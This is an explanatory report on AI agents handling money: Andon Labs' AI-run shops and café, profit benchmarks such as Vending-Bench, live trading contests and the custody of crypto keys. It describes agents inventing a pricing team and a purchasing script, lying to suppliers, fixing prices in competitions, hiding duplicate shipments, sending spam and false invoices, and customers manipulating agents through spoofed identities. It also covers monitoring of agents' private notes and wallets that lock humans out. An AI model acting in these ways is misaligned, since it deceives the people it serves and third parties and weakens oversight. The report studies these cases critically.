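The most expensive episode began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" and offered everything for $1. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It offered another customer $50 of store credit for $1, and a third then asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just bought. After $13 of other orders, he had $48,987 of credit left.

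The agent reported an account balance of about $1,001. It estimated that filling the Happy Hour orders would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue. Keeping its promises would therefore have cost almost 500 times its balance, and a limit on its card would not have stopped it from making them.

Andon Labs avoided most of the cost because the agent asked it for guidance and then cancelled orders from the Happy Hour. People also created a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only users' names, so it could not tell the two accounts apart. A person still had to make the final purchase, and nobody ordered the laptops. After a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on algorithms, an agent wrote an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license some to its vending business,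 but human reviewers stopped it.

These cases support keeping a person at the payment step, but that person needs accurate information, and the agents did not always provide it. Petersson asked an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b who made sure its prices were fair. It named four members of a pricing team that did not exist and said that at least two of them reviewed every change. Another agent, running on GPT-5, invented a script that it said logged into the company's Amazon account and filled the basket for a human to approve. The agent offered to stop using the script when Andon Labs threatened to replace its model or shut it down, but it never admitted that it had made the script up. A principal that believed the two agents would have overestimated its own checks on pricing and the second agent's access to the company's accounts.

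### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic and Andon Labs improved the office shop during 2025. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, named the business Vendings and Stuff, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. People still made every purchase for the shop.

Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and send customers a payment link to collect their money before ordering. Collecting payment first shortens the trading cycle, so the shop needs almost no float for a special order and isn't left with an unwanted cube if the customer changes their mind.

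One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to follow a simple procedure, researching a new product's price and delivery time before quoting for it. Its quotes became higher and its promised waits longer, but both were more realistic. A separate agent named Clothius took over custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, much of which sold at a decent profit. Even some tungsten cubes began to make money, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave logos on them.

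Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager named Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius to get Cash's approval for all financial decisions and to keep margins at 50% or higher. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

But Cash usually let Claudius treat customers leniently. It refused more than 100 such requests and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which can cost the shop more than the discounts they replace. If an item costs the shop $10 and sells for $20, a 25% discount still leaves a $5 profit, but a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves a $10 loss. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of Cash.

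Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their instructions. Cash's bookkeeping was also unreliable. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and understated the remaining gap by about $64. A second agent that runs on the same model is a limited check because it often won't catch the mistakes that the first one misses.

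### Customers who took control

Some of the employees' tricks went beyond getting a lower price. In the onion deal described earlier, Cash offered an engineer a fixed price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds. If the market price had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed the engineer $60, and if it had fallen to $0.50, the engineer would have owed the shop the same amount. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958.

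When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius suggested sending payment demands to the thieves, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to act as its security officer. It backed down when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

A vote on a name for the AI manager went even worse. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who should be manager, and announced that Mihir had won the job of chief executive. The project's overseers had to give the post to Cash. The chief executive approved the shop's financial decisions, so the mistake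 could have put a customer in charge of its prices.

Anthropic acknowledged that the shop's better results were partly due to employees growing tired of asking for deals. It therefore let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the systems from both phases in their newsroom, and the reporters soon found ways to get goods for free. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, the business finished with a loss of more than $1,000. The profits in Anthropic's offices are thus weak evidence that the agents could protect money from customers who were still pushing for discounts and free goods.

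At one of the other vending machines, a customer persuaded the agent to rate people's "trust" and "business" in every message. During the Happy Hour, it gave the man with $50,000 of credit ten out of ten on both. Andon Labs thought the agent was pursuing these scores far more than profit. Another agent created a board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman.

In each of these cases, control passed from the principal to the customers, and the agent gained nothing that would have survived a shutdown. If Andon Labs had switched off the Happy Hour agent before it cancelled anything, the customer could still have tried to spend his credit, and Andon Labs would have had to decide whether to honour it. An agent can therefore use an operating budget to give customers claims on its principal that remain after the agent is shut down.

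Andon Labs also looked for signs that its agents were seeking power. Other language models read the agents' messages as they came in, and staff and a stronger model reviewed longer stretches of the record. The company also gave the agents notebooks, told them that nobody else could see the notes, and then read the notes. The agents often tried to enter new markets and win customers, as most shop managers would. None refused maintenance or shutdown. In the shop with an AI manager, the two agents below it worked with it for months and did not try to overrule or bypass it.

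This is useful evidence against the idea that any agent with a budget will try to keep it, but people handled the purchases and refunds, so the agents had little opportunity to divert money. The record may also have worsened since. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a later summary of Andon Labs' work, lists collusion, lying and power-seeking among the problems the lab's deployments revealed.

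### Andon Market

Luna had more money than Claudius and could make some payments itself. The founders put Luna's budget in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna hired the staff and found contractors and painters.

Some news reports wrongly described Luna's independence as total. Luna needed approval for significant purchases, and the founders signed the lease, at $7,500 a month, although Luna claimed to have signed it. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) said that Luna had "complete control" and that the founders could sit back and observe. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* said it had authority over every meaningful decision, including opening hours and supplier contracts.

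Small purchases probably go straight onto the card, while large ones wait for a person's approval. This does not prevent overbuying. The Star reported that Luna could not stop ordering candles, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentioned large unnecessary orders in the shop's first two weeks. Either someone approved stock the shop did not need, or much of it came from purchases that needed no approval. A limit on each purchase does little to stop repeated small purchases from adding up unless the principal also limits total spending.

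In August 2026, several outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, wrote that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna repeatedly warned the employee and then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed and carried out the decision.

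Luna's role was like that of a supervisor who reports a problem to the personnel department. It had some authority, because its warnings and recommendation helped determine what the reviewers considered. But it could not fire anyone by itself, and it might not have applied its own policy at all without the reminder.

The shop's finances are harder to judge than those of a vending machine. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that was unlikely. It had spent about $13,000 by around the end of April, according to Sources. At a mark-up of $63 each, Luna would have to sell 120 tungsten cubes a month just to cover the rent. Petersson said that earlier vending agents kept buying because they did not understand how close they were to bankruptcy, whereas Luna had a firmer grasp of how much money it had.

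Both the shop and the Stockholm café were still losing money in September 2026, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs announcement. High rents and staff wages made it hard to profit, but the company said the agents' work had improved with each better model and expected both businesses to become profitable eventually.

The losses reflect Andon Labs' choices as well as Luna's ability. Andon Labs chose an expensive site and a business that needs staff, and it may value publicity or research more than sales. Felix Johnson, who leads the shop's human staff, said in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that they were "not pushing sales". In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. Luna conceded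 on its blog that some customers came because they were curious about AI, and that this curiosity would not sustain the shop for three years.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, run by another agent, Mona, which at first used Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that directs others handling buying, customer messages and deliveries. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

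Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the first few weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, described an agent spending its budget quickly. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The figures gave some support to both accounts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of an original budget of more than $21,000. Much of the spending went to one-time setup costs.

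Mona wasted some of the remaining money. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of workers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that it also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

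Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Once the record of an old order fell outside the window, Mona could no longer take that order into account. A principal can reduce this problem by making the agent check an up-to-date stock list before each order, much as Anthropic made Claudius check prices before quoting.

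Bad purchases of this kind don't reduce working capital at once. When a café spends $300 on gloves, its current assets stay the same, because $300 of supplies has replaced the cash. Working capital falls only when the café uses the gloves or writes them off. An agent can therefore waste much of its float while its accounts still look healthy, and a principal that watches only total assets will notice late.

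An Andon Labs employee who lived near the café looked after the till and the technical side but rarely visited, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). A reporter asked whether Mona wanted the café to make a lot of money. Mona replied that it had to, "because otherwise we cannot survive". A model's answer to a question like this is poor evidence of what it would do. The café's survival and the model's are also separate matters. ZenML reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before Andon Labs replaced it with one of OpenAI's GPT models, and the café stayed open. (The $6,000 probably leaves out much of the set-up cost, since the café had already used more than $15,000 of its budget by May.)

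Replacing the model did not solve the café's main problem, a lack of customers. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* gave early estimates of 50 to 80 customers a day. By November, the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, Mona's token costs, the charges for the text the model reads and writes, matched or exceeded revenue, so an AI manager can be too expensive for a small business even without a salary.

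Customers at the office vending machines could bargain with Claudius all day on Slack, and the machines lost much of their money by selling goods to them too cheaply. The café lost money mainly on setup, unnecessary supplies and the ordinary costs of staying open. Much of the evidence that customers can take control of an agent therefore comes from shops where they could negotiate with it directly.

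### Fifteen businesses on Pion

In September 2026, Andon Labs opened Pion, the system behind its own AI-run businesses, to outsiders through a waiting list. Pion gives long-running agents access to email, a phone, banking, a web browser and a secure place to run software. According to technews, Andon Labs wants to see agents try many more kinds of business than it could run itself. Its main concern has always been whether AI systems could gather resources in the real world. Supervised agents might make goods cheaper and start new companies, but a misaligned agent could spend what it earned on its own aims. The company accepts that many unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first.

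Andon Labs then used Pion to compare three of the latest models, as Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and every business had a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The agents could not contact potential customers uninvited, had to make refunds easy and had to deliver within 24 hours. They also had to sell something customers could not get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November.

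Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and losses of each business, and Faisal gives the revenue.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Share of its $5,000 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $1,013 | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | 26% |

The losses do not include the cost of running the models. Claude found customers for building-permit reports and same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than the sales could support. Only 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. Three days is also a short time to recover startup costs, so the results are weak evidence of which of the 15 businesses might have become profitable.

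Astra came first because the test ranked models by profit and Astra spent the least. Over a few days, not spending was the safest way to score well. Astra put only $65 per business into advertising and turned away willing customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly.

The three models also differed in what they were willing to do on their own. Gemini completed tasks that the others passed to a person, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to give a false birth date. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a test that allowed none.

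## How well do agents make entrusted money grow?

In simulations, the best models now turn $500 into more than $15,000 in a year. Models that had to find real customers or trade in real markets have mostly lost money, although those tests lasted only days or weeks. An agent that multiplies its float can soon direct far more money than the principal handed over, but if it loses the float, it can do little more until the principal refills it.

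### A simulated vending machine

The longest record of agents growing a sum of money comes from *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. The benchmark tests whether a model can keep a simple business going over a long period. It also measures how well models acquire capital, because many scenarios about dangerous AI depend on that ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model tested had runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into long "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear link to when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory probably doesn't explain them.

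Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine. It searches for suppliers, orders by email, moves goods from storage into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or offer one deal and deliver another, and even good ones can go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

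The instructions tell the agent to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year". They add that nothing except the final balance will count, and at least one version also told the agent to "do whatever it takes". "Your" is loose wording, because the same instructions say that the agent works for a company, which would have title to the money. The scoring also treats a payment to the company exactly like a loss, since both reduce the balance. (Whether an agent with this goal would resist a withdrawal is a separate question.)

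Record scores have risen quickly, by $822 a month on a straight-line fit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in late 2025 with about $5,500. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made just over $8,000. By late September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515.

The table uses results from the leaderboard, which averages five runs per model, and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which averages six.

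| Model | Average closing balance | Multiple of the $500 start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

A newer model does not always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 made about half as much as the older Opus 4.7. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. Opus 5's result on the leaderboard has a margin of about $2,100 either way, and it differs from Opus 4.7's by only $245. A principal that entrusts its money once should consider that spread as well as the average, because it gets one run rather than five.

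GPT-6 Astra gained about $41 a day on average. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could finish the year with roughly $63,000, a gain of about $171 a day. A typical shopkeeper might do much worse, but the estimate suggests that the models miss most of the available profit.

A principal would also have to pay for the model. Andon Labs put the fees for one simulated year at $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. The fees are a small part of each model's gain, unlike at the Stockholm café.

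### What separates good runs from bad ones

The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find cheap stock, either by haggling or by looking for other suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2 was bad at finding cheap stock because it bargained weakly and placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It ranked 12th in November 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

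Fable 5.2 also suspected throughout that it was in a test. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how far sales fall when the price rises). It took a supplier's closure for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. 新智元 points out that some of these guesses were right, since the published description of the test mentions dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands.

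A model that thinks its suppliers are imaginary may put less effort into dealing with them, or cheat them more readily, than it would in a real shop. So both the scores and the misconduct in these simulations are uncertain guides to how the same model would handle real money.

YC-Bench simulates a start-up company and gives agents far more money. Each of 12 models began with $200,000 and had a year to choose contracts, assign staff and meet a growing payroll. Only three consistently finished with more than they started with. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with an average of about $1.27 million, more than six times its starting capital. Agents could keep information over long periods only by writing it in a notebook, and those that used it well tended to do better. Nearly half of the bankruptcies came from accepting work from clients who were trying to exploit the company.

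Errors are more expensive for the start-up than for a vending machine because the start-up has a payroll. An idle vending machine costs $2 a day, so its agent can recover from a bad month. The start-up keeps paying wages while its agent works on a contract that will never pay, and the more the company has grown, the faster it runs out of cash.

### Competition and price-fixing

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each is scored separately. This gives them a reason to agree on prices instead of competing. Such price-fixing is illegal in most countries.

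Suppose two vending machines together sell 100 cans a day, and each can costs the operator $1. If both charge $2.50 and split the customers, each makes a profit of $75 a day. If one drops its price to $2.40 and takes all the customers, it makes $140 and the other makes nothing. If they then undercut each other until both charge $1.20 and split the customers again, each makes $10, and customers pay $130 a day less than at the start. An agent scored on its balance therefore has a reason to propose a minimum price and also a reason to break the agreement.

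In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) described a run with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The agents emailed each other under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices once they learned that they would share a busy San Francisco street. Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Over the whole run, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

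Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler to its rivals and used discounts to pressure them. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182, but that is exactly its score in the solo test, so the figure probably doesn't come from the competition.

An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had made a similar plan. It would have sold stock to a competing agent with the aim of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain" (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Fable 5 would have used $500 of someone else's money to gain influence over a second business, which resembles the route to power that Rajan and Zingales described.

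Across five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. Andon Labs found that this explained only part of the difference.

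Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect and is more willing to commit kinds that are harder to detect.

Three newer models played four Arena games in September. None colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected colluding about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Every model made less money than it had made playing alone.

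| Model | Alone | In competition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. That record alone is weak evidence of skill, because if the three models were equally good, there would be a one-in-three chance that one of them would win at least three games. GPT-6 Sol's large lead in the solo test makes luck a less likely explanation.

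### Gains from lying to suppliers

The three models that avoided price-fixing in September all deceived their suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00, a discounted price its current supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price, which saved 35 cents per can. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's price list.

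GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had failed to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments. A policy in the notes can outlast the conversation that produced it, and if a principal passes the notes to a replacement agent, it may follow the policy too.

The evidence is mixed on whether cheating helps an agent make money. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo score, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Fable 5 was the most eager to fix prices in its five Arena games and finished last. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so comparing their scores can't show how much lying affected their earnings.

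In a real business, the principal would receive the 35 cents a can and bear the consequences. A supplier that discovered the lie could end the relationship, and a regulator that discovered a cartel would fine the company. A principal that looked only at the closing balance would see that the agent was profitable but not how it had made the money.

### Finding real customers

Vending-Bench supplies its agents with simulated customers, so an agent that stocks popular drinks at sensible prices makes sales. A new business has to find people who want what it sells, and agents with real money have been poor at this, as the 15 loss-making businesses on Pion showed.

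Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an even less successful attempt. The company gave seven leading models $300 each, an unlocked computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". After 72 hours, none had earned anything. Almost every agent chose to spend most of its time asleep, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight.

Other agents were far too active. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a technology forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained in public. Qwen 3.8 also sent emails until its providers blocked them, then sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately.

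The agents spent only about $360 of their combined $2,100 on transactions, while the fees for running the models came to about $2,800. A spending cap would have limited the transactions but not the invoices the agents sent, because sending an invoice costs almost nothing. If a stranger had paid one, the shop account would have grown, but the principal would have owed the money back.

These results show that the Vending-Bench simulation leaves out one of the hardest parts of making money, so a score of 31 times the starting sum is weak evidence of what an agent could do with $500 in the open economy. A model that does well in the simulation might still succeed in a real shop, since the real tests were short and a business can easily take months to find its customers.

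### Trading with real money

A trader doesn't need to find customers, because an exchange always has someone willing to buy or sell. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 began Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says no human intervened. The models received only numerical data, and Nof1 gave them little guidance because it wanted to see whether they could trade systematically without special preparation.

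The models traded perpetual futures, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. These contracts follow the price of a currency such as bitcoin and never expire. Traders can use leverage to hold positions several times larger than their deposits. An agent with $10,000 and tenfold leverage can hold a $100,000 position, but if the price then moves 5% against it, the agent loses $5,000, half of its money. With leverage, an agent can lose all the money entrusted to it in a day.

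The season lasted about two and a half weeks and ended on 3 November. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

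Together the six accounts fell from $60,000 to $42,298, a loss of about 30%. The standings changed a lot during the contest. At one point Datawallet reported DeepSeek in the lead with a 46% gain, but DeepSeek later lost most of that gain and did not finish first. GPT-5 was down 75% at the same point, so it must have made about 65% on its remaining money by the end.

Such a short contest tells us little about skill. Suppose a trader has no skill and its account typically moves by 8% a day in either direction. Over 17 days, the typical swing would be 8% × √17, or about 33%, so one trader in four would finish at least 22% ahead by luck. Among six independent traders of this kind, the best would match or beat Qwen's return about four times in five.

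Suppose a trader has a real edge averaging 0.5% a day, which would be extraordinary. With the same daily swings, the average gain would take about 1,000 days to reach twice its margin of error, a common standard for ruling out luck. A principal can shorten the wait by running many separate accounts, but only if they don't all make the same bet. In Alpha Arena's first season, each model had one account, and all of them traded the same market in the same weeks.

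The heavy losses are slightly more informative than the wins. Four of the six models lost more than 40%, which suggests that they took risks too large for their deposits, whether or not they could predict prices. A principal can limit these risks without knowing how skilled the agent is, by capping leverage or closing the account after a set loss. Nof1's next season moved to US shares and ran each model under several sets of instructions, which makes it easier to distinguish a model's ability from luck in a single account.

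### Bargaining on someone's behalf

Anthropic's Project Deal comes closer to showing how much a better agent is worth to its principal, because it assigned the better agents at random. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Each agent interviewed its employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained with the other agents on Slack and closed deals without asking the employee to approve them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

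Anthropic ran the market four times and honoured the deals from only one run. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the runs. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. Opus also tended to sell the same item for a few dollars more, a noticeable difference when the average deal was worth a little over $20.

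The employees with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals about as fair as employees with the stronger agent did, since nobody could see the price a stronger agent would have got. A principal in an ordinary market can't see that price either, and may go on trusting an agent that regularly costs it money.

Some of the Opus users' gains came at other employees' expense. If an agent talks a seller down from $25 to $21, the buyer gains $4 that the seller loses. The extra deals, however, can leave both people better off, because both want the sale. Project Deal therefore suggests that stronger agents shift money towards their principals and also find trades that weaker ones miss.

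### Who gets the gain

None of the agents earned a share of any gains. The employees in Project Deal kept what their agents won for them. In Alpha Arena, Nof1 put up the money and took the profits and losses, though the exchange collected fees whether the agents won or lost. Bottleneck Labs paid for its agents' failures. The money in Vending-Bench was imaginary, but a real company in the same position would own the whole balance.

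Profit left in the account adds to the money an agent controls. A single vending machine can use only a limited amount of stock, so most of GPT-6 Astra's closing balance was probably the kind of spare cash Jensen worried about. An agent trading in Alpha Arena, by contrast, can put all its profit into larger positions.

In the vending business, the principal can profit without letting the agent control a growing sum of money. If Astra made its $41 a day evenly and the principal collected everything above $500 once a month, the agent would never hold more than about $1,750, and the principal would still receive about $15,000 over the year.

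## Can an AI agent hold money that nobody can take back?

A principal can collect an agent's profits every month only if the principal can still move the money. It can move money in its own bank account whatever the agent does, because a bank follows its customer's orders over those of the customer's software. Whoever knows the private key controls cryptocurrency, and engineers have found a way to keep that key from every person, including themselves. The bot that became famous as the first AI millionaire did not have this arrangement, and a human held its money.

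### How a wallet works

Cryptocurrency coins are entries in a blockchain's public ledger. A wallet stores the private key that authorises changes to those entries, not the coins themselves. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the key is a random number between 1 and roughly 2²⁵⁶, a range too large for anyone to find a particular key by guessing. The wallet calculates a public key from the private key, and a shorter address from the public key. These calculations are practically impossible to reverse, so people can publish an address without revealing the private key.

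To make a payment, the wallet writes an order with the recipient's address and the amount, and signs it with the private key. The computers that run the network check that the signature matches the sender's address, that the address has enough money and that the order is not a repeat, and then record the payment. They have no information about who legally owns the money, so they also accept payments signed by a thief who has the key. Nobody can reverse a payment afterwards, although the companies behind some tokens can freeze those tokens.

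As with a card, the model only requests the payment, and other software signs the order. People may say an agent "has a wallet" whether the software signs every request automatically or a person reviews each one first, and whether or not anyone else has a copy of the key. If the agent's software and the principal both have a copy, either can empty the wallet, so whoever moves the money first controls it.

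### Four ways to hold the key

| Arrangement | Who can pay | Who can stop the agent's spending | Who can recover the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person holds the key | That person | That person | That person |
| Several parties must sign | Any group with enough keys | The human signers, if the agent needs them | The human signers, if they have enough keys without the agent |
| A contract gives the agent a narrow role | The agent within set rules, and the owner | The owner, by cancelling the role | The owner, for whatever is left |
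| Secure hardware seals the key | Only the program inside | Whoever runs the machine or supplies the model | Nobody, unless the program has a way to return it |

The law firm Walkers (2025) describes the shared kind, a *multisignature* wallet, as a tool for communities that want several people to approve any spending. Humans who share such a wallet with an agent can recover the money on their own only if they have at least as many keys as a payment requires. For example, if a payment needs two of three keys and the agent has one, the agent cannot pay alone, but the two humans with the other keys can move all the money without it. If the wallet has two keys and needs both, a human with one key can block the agent's payments but cannot get the money back without the agent's signature.

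A narrow role suits an agent that has to pay many small bills without waiting for a person to approve each one. The money sits in a *smart contract*, a program on the blockchain that pays out only under fixed rules. For example, the owner can let the agent pay three named suppliers up to $100 a day, and can cancel that permission with a single signed order. Some companies apply similar rules just before signing a transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a service that keeps the signing key in secure hardware and accepts only requests for signatures. It can refuse requests that exceed a set amount, come too soon after the last one or name an unapproved recipient.

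Turnkey uses secure hardware to keep the key away from the agent. The same hardware can also withhold it from the humans, so that only the agent can make payments.

### Truth Terminal, the "AI millionaire"

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, released on the social network X in June 2024. On 9 July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the bot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). On 10 October, someone else created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on a joke religion the bot kept posting about. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and the value of all GOAT coins soon passed $200 million. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* reports that the coins people had given the bot rose in value to more than a million dollars.

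The bot could not spend any of this. In a post reproduced in IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey wrote that October that the wallet was "managed by me". Blockworks described signing transactions as a power the bot might receive one day. Ayrey could also change the bot's code or shut it down. Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to a person. The posts were partly Ayrey's work too, since he chose among the model's possible replies and approved what went out.

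Some research papers repeated the publicity. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) states that Truth Terminal independently manages its own wallet, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it similarly. Ayrey's statement is better evidence, because he knew who had the key and had good reason to play up the bot's independence.

Since then, custody has only moved from one person to several. On 27 November, Ayrey announced that the funds were moving to a multisignature address with signers around the world, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?*. In January 2025, he said that a foundation now managed the wallet and the bot's intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) adds that this was a short-term solution and that the long-term aim was to make Truth Terminal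 an autonomous entity.

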